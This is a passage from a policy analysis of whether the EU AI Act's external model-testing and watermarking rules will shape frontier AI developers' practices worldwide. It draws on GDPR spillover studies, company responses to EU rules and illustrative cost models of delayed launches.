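Crum, of Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, doubts that the EU will set the world's rules for AI, but he does not expect governments to go entirely separate ways. He draws on "experimentalist governance", a theory by Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin about independent governments that face the same problem when none knows which remedy works best. Each government sets its own priorities, tries its own methods, watches the others' results, and copies what seems to work and suits conditions at home. Their rules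 may converge over time or remain different where circumstances differ.

Crum places experimentalism and the Brussels effect on the same spectrum. He accepts that the AI Act will influence other governments, but expects the influence to be limited and to run in both directions. In model testing, another government might copy the Code's rules on evaluators' access but reject its exemption for models similar to older ones. The AI Office might in turn adopt a test for biological risks that British researchers designed.

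He gives several reasons why AI should follow this pattern. When the EU wrote its rules on privacy and online hate speech, it could build on long experience with similar problems outside the internet. With AI, regulators are much less certain what harms to expect. Companies also have an interest in regulation because they cannot win enough public trust on their own, so they may welcome rules in many countries instead of reluctantly adopting whichever is strictest.

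Much of the EU's past influence on digital companies came through a few large platforms that could not easily split their networks by region. Crum argues that AI applications are more like plug-ins, because a carmaker or software company can replace one model with another and adapt the result for each market. He therefore considers them "far from non-divisible" and expects a more fragmented market in which governments have room to choose their own approaches.

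Crum also finds the Act too unfinished for others to copy as a whole, because it mostly lays down procedures and leaves the standards for later. It combines national supervision of most high-risk uses with central supervision of general-purpose models, and he thinks one approach may come to dominate the other. The companies and experts who help write codes of practice also bring knowledge from other markets, so on his account the EU's testing rules would contain foreign ideas from the start.

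The early diplomatic evidence fits his expectation. At a Paris summit in February 2025, governments adopted a statement that shared many of the Act's concerns but did not explicitly cite the Act as a major inspiration. China and all the EU member states supported it, while the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, an article from the Center for European Policy Analysis, reports that the Act has inspired few copies. The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo blames the Act's complexity, because it combines product-safety audits, tests for fundamental rights and voluntary codes in one law. Other scholars say that the EU moved ahead of international efforts such as the G7's.

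Some researchers expect less cooperation than Crum does. *AI regulation* models AI policy as a repeated game between governments and companies. It predicts that neither the EU nor the United States will impose its rules on the rest of the world, because other countries have too much at stake to let them. The result would be fragmentation with "occasional bursts of cooperation", and some countries might accept worse AI models at home to gain an advantage over their rivals.

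Slaughter and May reach a similar conclusion about the EU's influence by looking at who tests models. Much of the international debate has moved to the cyber risks of frontier models, AI agents and possible future systems with human-level general ability. Governments and industry leaders are developing or proposing other ways to test models independently before release, including a voluntary American framework and the work of the UK's AI Security Institute. The firm thinks such testing could have more force than the Act, which generally leaves testing to developers, who are under pressure to release models quickly. The Act might then end up "downstream" of rules made elsewhere.

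The firm considers the evidence for the Brussels effect mixed. As evidence for it, the firm sees similarities to the Act in South Korea's AI law and a Brazilian bill, and cites Anthropic's decision to watermark text worldwide, which Anthropic linked to the Act.

Crum's argument about the market is much stronger for applications than for the underlying models. A carmaker may be able to swap models easily, but it has only a few frontier models to choose from, and their developers sell to many businesses at once. The 12 developers in Nagrath's count are a concentrated group. Crum's description of the rules as open-ended also fits the Act better than the Code, which is more specific.

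Experimentalism is also mainly a theory about governments. Regulators could keep borrowing from one another for years while every frontier developer adopted the same testing practice because that was easier than following each new rule separately. The small number of laws modelled on the AI Act is therefore weak evidence of how companies behave.

Slaughter and May's comparison also has a gap, because it leaves out the Code's requirement for outside evaluators. That requirement applies to cyber offence and loss of control, two of the subjects the firm says attention has shifted to. The American framework is voluntary, whereas the Commission can fine a developer whose evaluations fall short of the Act.

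The Act could still end up following practice set elsewhere in another way. If a government institute in London or Washington had already thoroughly tested a developer's model, the developer might offer those results to the AI Office as its external evaluation. The EU would then enforce a duty to test, while other governments decided what the tests consisted of.

### What would decide between them

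The three views can each be right about part of a company's conduct. A developer might test its models once for every market, write its Model Report only for the AI Office, and have begun outside testing for reasons unrelated to the EU. Four questions separate the views, and different answers would favour each:

| Question | One worldwide practice | Separate compliance | One influence among several |
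|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of separation: how expensive is it to test or release differently for Europe? | Delays and second versions cost more than testing for everyone | A later EU launch or EU-only paperwork is cheap | Separation is cheap enough for governments to maintain different rules |
| Record of earlier EU rules: what changed outside Europe? | Companies changed their products and internal processes worldwide | Companies made the changes mainly for Europeans | Other governments copied some parts and rejected or adapted others |
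| Conduct so far: what have developers done since August 2025? | They complete the same outside tests before launching anywhere | They launch later in the EU, or use outside testers only for EU releases | Their testing combines the demands of several governments |
| Cause: why do developers use outside testers? | They began or expanded worldwide testing because of EU rules | EU rules changed their testing only for Europe | Other governments, customers or the companies' own policies explain much of the testing |

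## Can a developer test or release differently for Europe?

External evaluators' findings about a model apply wherever people use it, so a developer that sells one model worldwide cannot have it tested for Europe alone. The developer can easily launch the model a month later in Europe than elsewhere, though, or send a report only to EU regulators. How hard it is to treat Europe separately therefore depends on which EU requirements the developer wants to limit to Europe.

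### Which parts can stop at the EU's border

A trained model consists of its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. A developer that offers the same model in Paris and São Paulo runs copies of the same weights for both cities. If evaluators find that the model can write a working attack on widely used banking software, the copy that serves São Paulo can write it too.

The burdens of testing are just as hard to confine to Europe. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that outside access can expose trade secrets and take up staff time. Evaluators who see the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words may be able to work out details of its size and architecture. Those who test for several companies may unintentionally pass know-how between them. A leak would harm the developer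 in every market, and its employees would spend about as long supervising evaluators for a European launch as for a worldwide one. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these problems with methods from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically and a dedicated contact for the evaluators.

A few tests are specific to one region. Evaluators might check whether a model can manipulate people in Polish, or try to get around a filter that only European users have. But most tests for dangerous capabilities measure what the weights can do, so the results also apply in other markets unless the developer sells a different model there.

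Safeguards are easier to vary by region if they sit outside the model's weights, like the output filter in Anderljung's example. A model's learned tendency to refuse dangerous requests is part of its weights, so a developer that wanted a more permissive model for other markets would have to maintain a second version. Fitting cyber safeguards only to the European service would also weaken the developer's case to the AI Office that the risk to Europe is acceptable, because an attacker on another continent can target a hospital in Lyon.

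A developer can easily release a model in different countries at different times. However, Slaughter and May note that the AI Act also covers AI systems run from abroad if people use their output in the EU. A single AI-generated post written in the United States and shared on European social media could in theory bring the system's provider within the Act. The Commission's guidelines on transparency say that incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use should not do so on its own, but terms of use that forbid European use may not be enough to protect a provider. The rule on output used in the EU concerns AI systems, the products that companies build on models. The duty to evaluate falls on a model's provider once the model is on the EU market, so output that reaches the EU unintentionally is a much bigger problem for labelling than for testing.

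Paperwork such as the Model Report is the easiest part to confine to Europe. Public documents are harder to confine because anyone can read them. According to an OpenAI help page, the company publishes summaries of its training data to meet its obligations under the Act, and these are also available to a novelist in Canada.

The Code promises researchers access after release, and a developer can only partly limit the benefits to Europe. The developer chooses among applicants and could favour those in Europe. Companies already restrict other tools in a similar way. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, only eligible organisations, including regulators, fact-checkers, independent researchers and EU civil society groups, can use the software that detects text written by the company's Claude models. But if a researcher in Vienna finds a flaw in a model, users in Toronto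 can learn of it too, because the Code protects researchers who publish.

### What it costs to wait

Testing is hard to split by region but release dates are easy to vary, so a developer's main decision is whether to make customers outside Europe wait for the evaluators too. An example with invented figures shows what that decision depends on.

Suppose a new model will add $10 million a day to a company's profit outside the EU and $2.5 million a day inside it. External testing costs $3 million and delays the launch by 28 days (the 20 business days that the Code suggests). The model will be worth selling for 180 days, until a fixed date when a better one replaces it, so the company never recovers the profit it loses by launching late.

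If the company delays its launch everywhere until testing is done, it loses $12.5 million a day for 28 days, or $350 million, and the $3 million test brings the total to $353 million. If it delays only the EU launch, it loses $70 million in European profit and pays for the test and for keeping the regions apart. Calling that last cost *S*, the total is $73 million plus *S*. If it skips the EU altogether, it needs no test but loses $2.5 million a day for 180 days, or $450 million.

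For a delay of *d* days, the costs in millions of dollars are:

- waiting everywhere: 3 + 12.5*d*
- launching in the EU later: 3 + 2.5*d* + *S*

Waiting everywhere is cheaper only if *S* is greater than 10*d*, the profit the company would lose outside the EU.

| Choice | Cost with a 28-day delay | Cost with a 3-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| Wait everywhere | $353 million | $40.5 million |
| Launch in the EU later | $73 million + *S* | $10.5 million + *S* |
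| Skip the EU | $450 million | $450 million |
| Waiting everywhere beats a later EU launch if | *S* is over $280 million | *S* is over $30 million |

A company that serves the EU pays for the test whether it delays its launch everywhere or only in the EU, so the price of the test doesn't affect that choice. Fixed compliance costs cancel out in the same way in Siegmann and Anderljung's formula. European profit doesn't affect the choice either, but it determines whether the company should serve the EU at all, which is Bradford's condition of market size. Once the company has decided to stay, the cost of delaying the launch everywhere depends on the size of its business outside the EU.

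*S* includes the work of blocking European users and running two launches, the irritation of a multinational customer whose New York office has a tool that its Paris office cannot use, and any damage to the developer's reputation in Europe. Few companies would put the total at $280 million for a four-week delay. A figure above $30 million is more plausible, at least for a company with many large European customers.

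Shortening the delay changes the decision because much of *S* is a fixed cost. The company has to build the regional block and explain the delay to customers whether it lasts three days or 28. If *S* were proportional to the delay, a shorter test would reduce the cost of both choices without changing which was better.

A developer can shorten the delay without shortening the test if the evaluators work at the same time as its own staff. Suppose the staff need 25 days to test the finished model and the evaluators need 28. The evaluators hold up the launch by 28 days if they start when the staff finish, but by only three if both start on the same day. Testing in parallel therefore makes one worldwide launch much more attractive, and a developer that plans this way may never have to choose between its European customers and the others. However, the model may change while the evaluators are working,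 and they may then have to repeat some tests on the version that will go on sale.

Developers have often kept the delay short by giving evaluators little time. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators still tended to get days rather than weeks. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A test this short is easy to apply worldwide, but it is more likely to miss a dangerous ability.

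If the AI Office insisted on 20 business days with the finished model, the tests would probably improve, but developers would have more reason to launch elsewhere first. The problem is worst for the most important releases. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators may only need to question a model and read its answers if it is a minor update, but might need full access to its internals if it is a large step up from earlier models. A model that is a large step up is likely to take longer to test, and each day of delay is likely to cost its developer more.

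If the developer launches in the EU later, outsiders still test the model that people elsewhere use, but only after it has launched elsewhere, when problems may be hard to fix. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can add a filter or replace the model for everyone, but withdrawing a product that customers have built into their work is harder than postponing a launch. If the developer has published the weights for download, it cannot recall the copies.

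Skipping the EU is the worst outcome for users elsewhere, because the EU rules then give the developer no reason to arrange an outside test. In the example, skipping the EU costs the developer $97 million more than delaying the launch everywhere. It would become the cheaper of the two if the delay reached 36 days, but the developer would still do better to launch late in the EU unless keeping the regions apart was extremely expensive.

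### Running a separate model for Europe

A developer that gave Europeans a permanently different model would also face the computing costs that Slaughter and May warns of, though the firm gives no figures. Much of this expense comes from idle machines. Each version of a large model needs its own groups of chips to hold its weights in memory. A developer with one version can use the same chips for Europeans during their working day and for Americans a few hours later. With two, it has to reserve enough chips for each version's busiest hour, or keep moving weights on and off the machines as demand shifts.

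Suppose, again with invented figures, that Europe needs 30 groups of chips at its busiest hour and the rest of the world needs 100. Because these hours fall at different times of day, the two together never need more than 115. A developer with one model therefore needs 115 groups, while one with a separate European model needs 130, or 13% more. It would also have to test and maintain both models, since retraining can change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways.

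These costs discourage a developer from changing the weights for Europe, but the duty to arrange external testing does not require this. Launching later in Europe avoids most of the expense, because Europeans can keep using the previous model, which the developer may well be running for other customers anyway. Filters and similar settings also avoid it if the same copy of the model can handle requests with and without them.

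### The text watermark

Developers have already had to decide whether to apply one EU requirement only in Europe, though it concerned labelling, not testing. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark its output so that software can recognise it as artificial. The Commission published a voluntary code on transparency, separate from the Code of Practice for general-purpose models. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* (2026) reports that about 190 organisations signed it. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the part for providers.

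Text is the hardest kind of output to mark. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains the company's method, a version of one that Google DeepMind published in 2024. A language model writes one word at a time, and often several words would do equally well. After "The weather today was cold and", it might choose "overcast" or "grey". Normally a random number determines the choice, but the watermark uses a secret key and the preceding words instead. Readers can't see the watermark, but someone with the key can calculate how likely it is that Claude wrote a long passage. The method adds no words, barely affects speed and, in Anthropic's tests, had no effect on quality.

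On 14 August 2026 Anthropic announced that it would apply the watermark worldwide. It said that it was doing so to comply with the AI Act, that it did not yet have "a durable way to scope it by region", and that it would continue to evaluate other approaches. In November it was still marking text wherever it offered Claude and had extended the watermark to many older models, including those available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services.

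This fits the definition of a de facto Brussels effect, and American law offers no obvious alternative explanation. California's AI Transparency Act took effect in the same week, but the law firm Barnes & Thornburg points out that it covers images, video and audio, not text.

Anthropic did not explain why it was hard to limit the watermark to Europe. The decision puzzled Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, because the method works while the model is writing and needs no retraining or second model. In principle, the company could therefore switch it on only for European users. Someone replied that Anthropic cannot know where a text will end up, so it can comply reliably only by marking everything. Raschka objected that, by this logic, a drug company could not sell a medicine in the United States because someone might export it to Europe, and suggested making the exporter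 liable instead.

Slaughter and May suggest that Anthropic may have wanted to avoid the computing costs of serving regions separately. That would make sense if marked and unmarked versions had to run on different machines, but the method as Anthropic describes it does not obviously require this. Separating regions would probably also be difficult because many people use Claude through other companies' products. If a Texas firm builds an app on Claude and sells it in Spain, Anthropic may see only the Texas firm's requests.

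OpenAI took a narrower approach. In August it focused mainly on marking images and audio, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection*, which noted that providers had until 2 December to bring older models into line. On 5 October OpenAI announced a text watermark for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, which it would introduce over the following weeks for eligible users in the EU only. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can switch the watermark on in any country, but it is off by default, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. The Texas firm must therefore decide for itself whether its Spanish customers' text needs a mark.

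OpenAI had reasons not to extend the watermark to other customers. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations, and the company said a regional start would give it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback". Its detector found the mark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words), but the rate fell to 17% when a quarter of the words were changed.

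Many users also dislike watermarking. Search Engine Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped an earlier watermarking plan by September 2024, after a company survey found that almost 30% of ChatGPT users would use ChatGPT less if it added watermarks. Anthropic's announcement provoked anger online, partly from people who feared that the watermark would mark their own writing as AI text after light editing. The blogger Manton Reece (2026) called the effort "largely misguided" and hoped that OpenAI would not expand it beyond the EU.

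In Siegmann and Anderljung's formula, a watermark costs almost nothing to add but can reduce revenue from customers who dislike it, so a company that expects to lose many of them will pay more to keep the European version in Europe. Two companies with similar products made different choices about the same rule within two months, so non-divisibility depends on a company's systems and customers as well as on the technology. Non-divisibility can also be temporary, as Bradford warned. Anthropic's worldwide watermark may last only until the company finds a reliable way to limit it to Europe.

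OpenAI decides whether to watermark text based on where the user is, so someone in the United States can generate unmarked text that is later published in Germany. If the Commission decided that such text needed a mark too, OpenAI would have a strong reason to apply the watermark everywhere.

External testing differs from watermarking because it happens once for a set of weights, whereas a watermark has to be added to every answer. OpenAI can leave the watermark out of an answer to a user in Brazil, but it cannot give that user an untested copy of a model that evaluators have already examined. Watermarking also does not delay a launch, so neither company's choice shows whether it would hold back a model worldwide for 28 days. The watermark is a better guide to safeguards that a developer might add after an evaluation. If evaluators find that a model gives too much help to hackers, the developer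 could add an output filter, and OpenAI's approach suggests that a company can limit such a filter to Europe when its other customers would object to it.

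## What did earlier EU rules change outside Europe?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. It requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data, and lets people ask to see, correct or delete what a company holds on them. Like the AI Act, it applies to foreign companies that serve Europeans and sets maximum fines as a share of worldwide turnover.

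The GDPR is the usual example of the Brussels effect in technology. Rustad and Koenig wrote in *Towards a Global Data Privacy Standard* (2019) that the major American data processors were adopting policies in line with it. Much of the case for a worldwide effect rests on announcements by a few large companies. Researchers who measured what websites and companies actually did found a smaller and less even effect.

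### Tracking on websites

Most web pages load material such as advertisements, videos or visitor-counting tools from other companies' servers. Each request can give the other company information about the visitor. The company can also reply with a cookie, a small file that lets it recognise the same browser later.

Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, counted the outside domains that 110,706 websites contacted between May 2017 and November 2018. They sorted the sites by where the owner was based and whether the site had a European audience. The GDPR does not apply when a site based outside the EU serves people outside the EU, so a change on these sites would suggest a Brussels effect. About 62% of the sample fell into this group. The researchers allowed for the trend in each group and estimated how far the numbers dropped when the law took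 effect:

| Owner | Audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Change in outside domains contacted | Change in those that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the EU | In the EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| In the EU | Outside the EU | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Outside the EU | In the EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Outside the EU | Outside the EU | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

Sites in the last group contacted about 15 outside domains on average, so a fall of 2.2% meant roughly one fewer domain for every three sites. But by November 2018 these sites were contacting more outside domains than before the law. Their use of cookies had returned to its earlier level by October, whereas it stayed lower on the sites the GDPR covered. Cookie use then declined in all four groups at about the time Apple and Firefox introduced new tracking protection in their browsers.

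Peukert and colleagues make no strong causal claim, because they had no comparison group of sites that the GDPR could not have influenced. The timing does point to the law, since requests to Facebook's own servers fell much more when the GDPR took effect than when the Cambridge Analytica data scandal broke two months earlier.

The drop outside the law's reach is harder to explain. A site with no European audience has no need for a separate European version, so the cost of running two versions cannot explain the drop there. Some owners may have been unsure whether the GDPR covered them, since regulators and courts had not yet settled its territorial scope. Others may have had European visitors who were missing from the data.

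The law also increased Google's worldwide share of the web technology market. Google lost some business, but its competitors lost proportionally more.

The reductions that Peukert and colleagues measured came mostly from less popular sites. Popular sites often treat visitors differently depending on where they are. Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026), in *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, visited the same 525 globally popular sites from servers in ten countries and compared the 420 that loaded from all ten. Sites connected to an average of 4.8 trackers when visited from Germany or Spain, and 9.7 when visited from the eight countries outside the EU. The average was highest for visits from California, at 11.7.

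Yu and colleagues found that 119 of the 420 sites (28%) showed cookie banners in all ten countries, which they consider a moderate Brussels effect. But about 310 of the sites showed a banner in Germany, so fewer than four in ten of those showed one in all ten countries. The researchers conclude that EU law works mainly as a "Brussels shield", protecting people in Europe from tracking practices that continue elsewhere.

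Earlier research found a similar divide. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a systematic review, describes an inspection of 100,000 popular websites that pointed to a "two-class internet". For EU visitors, 49% of the top 1,000 sites and 26% of the whole sample did not place cookies without consent, and American visitors also benefited, but less.

*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation on Online Usage Behavior* (2024) compares online usage covered by the GDPR with visits by people outside the EU to sites outside the EU. If all those outside sites had applied the EU's rules to everyone, the comparison would have shown little difference. It found that the GDPR reduced usage, and the estimated reduction was larger when the researchers excluded the sites most likely to have followed EU rules voluntarily. This evidence is indirect, but it is consistent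 with some sites outside the EU adopting the rules and others not.

### Rights for people outside Europe

The GDPR regulates more than tracking. In *Cost-Based California Effects* (2022), Frankenreiter asked whether websites also gave Americans the new rights that Europeans had gained. The title refers to an older version of Bradford's idea, in which carmakers build all their American cars to California's strict emission standards because making two versions would cost more.

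Frankenreiter scored the privacy policies of 150 websites popular in the United States, all run from outside the EU, on nine GDPR requirements, such as the right to have data deleted. By October 2018, 52 of the sites met most of the requirements for European users, but only 10 did for Americans. The average site met 2.98 requirements for Europeans and 1.23 for Americans. Protection for Americans had improved on 44 sites since April and weakened on only 10, but 58 sites explicitly treated Europeans better.

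Frankenreiter then looked at the 70 sites that had strengthened their policies for at least some users. The larger sites were more likely to give everyone the same rights, and the share of European visitors made no clear difference. If some sites had included Americans to avoid the cost of telling users apart, this should have been more common among sites with a large share of European visitors and among small sites, where telling them apart costs more per user.

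Dating and adult sites were especially likely to treat all users alike, probably because their customers care a great deal about privacy. Frankenreiter suggests that the largest companies may also have wanted to reassure users who distrusted them, or to persuade American regulators that new laws were unnecessary.

Seventy sites is a small sample, and companies can easily limit the rights in a privacy policy to one group of users. Frankenreiter acknowledges that companies would find it harder to limit changes in a site's basic structure to one group.

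*Filling the Void* (Marotta-Wurgler and Davis, 2024) found more evidence of a Brussels effect. It compared the privacy policies that 177 firms used in the United States and the EU, and 75% of the firms used the same policy in both. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis consider their findings consistent with the idea that companies adopt one standard to avoid the cost of meeting several. Marotta-Wurgler said in an interview for NYU Law's *Catching Spills* that firms were more likely to offer Americans the protections that were cheaper to provide.

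But the strongest predictor was whether a firm had a physical presence in the EU. Marotta-Wurgler suggested that this is because European colleagues, perhaps including in-house lawyers, convince the American part of a company that the GDPR is important. Davis added that many American policies still did not comply with it.

These results conflict less with Frankenreiter's than they seem to, because a single privacy policy can give different rights to users in different places. Pinterest's American policy, for example, listed the rights to see, correct and delete data, but offered them only to users in the European Economic Area. The samples also differ, since Frankenreiter studied heavily visited websites and Marotta-Wurgler and Davis studied firms across several markets.

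*Measuring the Brussels Effect through Access Requests* (Mahieu, Asghari and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when people try to use these rights, which neither of the studies above does. The researchers recruited people in Canada and the EU to request their personal data from 35 airlines and social media companies, then compared the responses with those in similar studies from 2013. The companies had become better at answering both Canadians and Europeans, even though Canada had not changed its federal law in the meantime.

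Mahieu and colleagues attribute this mainly to enforcement. The GDPR's requirements were very similar to those of the EU law it replaced, but it gave regulators much stronger powers to punish violations. Canadians already had a right to see their data under Canadian law, so the threat of European fines seems to have improved compliance with that right.

Websites did not necessarily change in countries that copied the GDPR but enforced their versions less. South Korea, like the EU, requires websites to obtain consent before tracking people, but Yu and colleagues found that 75.9% of popular Korean sites connected to at least one tracker, while only 1.8% displayed a cookie banner. Brazil modelled its law closely on the GDPR but has mostly punished data breaches. Popular Brazilian sites connected to more trackers on average than those in most of the other countries.

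### What individual companies chose

Companies responded to the GDPR in very different ways:

| Company | What it did for Europeans | What it did for others |
|---|---|---|
| Google and Facebook | Rewrote their privacy policies | Used essentially the same policies |
| Microsoft | Provided the rights in the GDPR | Extended the main rights to consumers worldwide |
| Airbnb | Let users request deletion of their data | Offered this to everyone in 2018, then limited it to "certain jurisdictions" in January 2019 |
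| Pinterest | Added new rights to its policy | Used the same text but did not offer others those rights |
| Amazon and WhatsApp | Introduced new policies | Kept the old policies in the United States |
| *Los Angeles Times* and *Chicago Tribune* | Blocked their websites | Carried on as before |

The newspapers based their decision on market size, since European readers were presumably worth less to them than the cost and risk of complying. Facebook owned WhatsApp, so the same group used a uniform policy for one service and separate policies for another.

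Facebook's worldwide policy also gave people outside Europe less than it appeared to. Until 2018, its European subsidiary provided the service to about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and the Middle East. Frankenreiter notes that Facebook transferred these users to an American company before the GDPR took effect.

The GDPR covers data that a European business handles in the course of its work, even if the person lives outside Europe. A user in India whose contract was with Facebook's Irish company might therefore have been able to rely on EU law. Under a contract with the American company, that user had to rely on Facebook's own promises, which it did not always keep. For example, Facebook said it would use facial recognition only if people turned it on, but it turned the feature on automatically for many Americans.

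A company can also withdraw what it once offered everyone, as Airbnb did. Frankenreiter warns that if the EU adds requirements, companies that apply its rules worldwide may decide it is now cheaper to treat the EU separately.

### Charging ports and app stores

Apple has applied one EU rule to iPhones worldwide and another only to iPhones in Europe. A 2022 EU law requires new phones sold in the EU from the end of 2024 to have a USB-C charging port. Apple switched to USB-C worldwide with the iPhone 15 in September 2023. Switching only in Europe would have required two versions of the phone and its accessories, and USB-C was also useful to customers elsewhere who already charged other devices with it.

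Under the Digital Markets Act, by contrast, Apple began in March 2024 to let iPhone users in the EU install apps from rival app stores, but it did not extend this to the United States. Apple earns commission through its own store, so it had a reason to limit the change, and its software could check a user's region. Siegmann and Anderljung had predicted in 2022 that much of the Act would not have a strong de facto Brussels effect.

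In June 2024 Apple also said it would not offer several new features in the EU that year, including its Apple Intelligence AI tools, citing uncertainty about the Act. European iPhone users received Apple Intelligence in spring 2025, several months after Americans.

These cases suggest that companies apply EU rules worldwide when separate versions are expensive or when the change appeals to customers elsewhere. They tend to limit a rule to Europe when software can sort users by location and following the rule everywhere would cost them revenue. The text watermark partly fits this pattern, since OpenAI limited it to the EU while Anthropic said it had no lasting way to do so.

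A company's reputation and its relations with regulators can tip the balance, as they may have done for Google and Facebook.

### How model testing compares with data protection

Frontier developers have much more to lose in the EU than the newspapers, which could give up their European readers. They are also far fewer than the websites the GDPR covers, which range from local shops to Google, so an average for 100,000 of those websites is weak evidence of how a dozen large companies will behave.

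The biggest online services are a better comparison for frontier AI developers, and by Frankenreiter's count, four of the five largest adopted the GDPR's terms worldwide. This makes it more likely that large developers would follow the same testing practice worldwide, though if even one did not, far fewer people would be using tested models.

**Regulatory capacity.** By March 2026, according to Yu and colleagues, European authorities had fined companies 833 times under the GDPR for using personal data without a sufficient legal basis, for a total of about €3 billion. The AI Office gained its power to fine only in August 2026. It can fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover, which is similar to the GDPR's maximum of 4%.

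If Mahieu and colleagues are right about enforcement, testing outside Europe should improve more once the AI Office starts using its powers than it did when the duties began in August 2025. But companies sometimes change their practices before anyone is fined. In the two weeks around the GDPR's start date, websites popular in the United States added an average of almost 20% new text to their privacy policies.

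Members of the public also help enforce the GDPR. Someone whose request a company ignores can complain to a regulator or sue for damages. An ordinary chatbot user has no personal right to an external evaluation and would probably never notice if one had not taken place.

A company that met the GDPR in 2018 usually satisfied American law too, because the United States had no comparable general privacy law. Similarly, a thorough external evaluation would rarely break the rules of a less strict country.

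However, it is harder to tell how strict the EU's testing standard is. A website either lets users delete their data or does not, but people can disagree about how long an evaluation should last. A developer could therefore apply the EU standard worldwide without improving its testing much.

**Inelasticity.** A company cannot escape either law by moving its headquarters. Facebook could move its Indian users to an American contract, but it could not take its French users outside the GDPR that way. The two laws differ more in the cost of extending compliance to customers elsewhere. A website that tracks Americans less may earn less from each of them, whereas external testing has no such cost per user.

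Many GDPR rights apply to one person at a time. When someone asks a company to delete their data, the company can check where they live before replying. A developer cannot divide an evaluator's findings by user in this way, so Frankenreiter's figures probably understate how far the benefits of testing would spread if a developer sold the same model everywhere.

Internal procedures may be the part of the GDPR most similar to external testing. A company that has trained staff and built a system to find one person's data can use both to handle requests from anyone. That may explain why the companies in the Canadian study improved, although Mahieu and colleagues put more weight on enforcement. Similarly, a developer that already has contracts with evaluators and secure access for them could use both for all its launches.

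Worldwide testing might make Americans wait for a product, whereas worldwide compliance with the GDPR did not, because a website could stay online while its owner rewrote its privacy policy. Apple's delay of its AI tools is therefore a better guide than the GDPR to what a developer might do if testing held up a launch.

Users can also see much of what the GDPR requires, including privacy settings and cookie banners. A dating site can attract customers by promising to delete their data on request. Few people choose a chatbot because outsiders tested whether it could help someone make a pathogen, so developers gain less from advertising their tests to ordinary users. Business customers may care more, particularly banks and hospitals that would suffer if a model helped attackers.

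But visibility can also give companies a reason to apply a rule only in Europe. Cookie banners irritate people, and many sites don't show them to visitors from outside the EU. An external evaluation doesn't interrupt anyone's work, so a developer could test the model its American customers use without annoying them.

The difference in visibility also affects what researchers can find out. Yu and colleagues could load a website from Berlin and Los Angeles and count the trackers, but outsiders can learn how many days evaluators had, or which version of the model they tested, only if the developer or the evaluators disclose it.

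## What have developers done since the EU rules applied?

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole Code of Practice, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also lists xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, but only as a signatory of the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign. The best-known Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, are not on the list either.

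The total of 21 is a poor measure of testing, since the safety chapter matters only to the few providers of models with systemic risk. Other companies can sign it, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they then have to specify which of their models they will apply it to.

### Reasons for signing and refusing

OpenAI regarded the Code as a workable way to meet the EU's rules and grow in Europe, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. Anthropic said the Code advanced transparency, safety and accountability. Google signed too, but warned that the Act and the Code could slow the development and use of AI in Europe. Bertuzzi reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration accused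 the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

xAI signed only the Code's safety and security chapter, explaining that it "supports AI safety", according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. It objected that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation, and that the copyright provisions went too far. Because it did not sign the other chapters, it has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's rules on copyright and transparency. For testing, xAI has made the same commitments as a full signatory, because all the commitments on external evaluators are in the safety chapter.

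Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports his objections that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and that some of its measures went far beyond the Act. But a year later Meta accepted another voluntary EU code, on labelling AI content (De Biase, 2026, *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*).

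### Companies that cite the Act

The Thomson Reuters Foundation examined disclosures from a much larger group of 2,973 companies worldwide and found that 47% of those citing the AI Act were headquartered outside the EU. According to Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, the foundation called this evidence of a Brussels effect that "is not yet broad-based".

The 47% from outside the EU amounts to just under 100 companies, or about 3% of the sample. Only 13% of the sample had a formal framework for governing AI, and 53% of those companies cited the Act in it.

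Hajdari writes that these companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but the Act also applies to foreign companies that supply the EU market. North American companies make up almost 40% of the non-EU group, and Hajdari describes many of them as American technology and healthcare firms with significant EU business. Such a firm may cite the Act only because it has to comply with it, which would be extraterritorial reach rather than a Brussels effect.

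Citing a law also doesn't show that a company tests its models. Only 12.4% of the companies in the sample had a policy requiring a person to review individual decisions made by AI. Few companies in the sample are likely to train frontier models, so most would have none for an external evaluator to test.

### Outside testing before and after the rules

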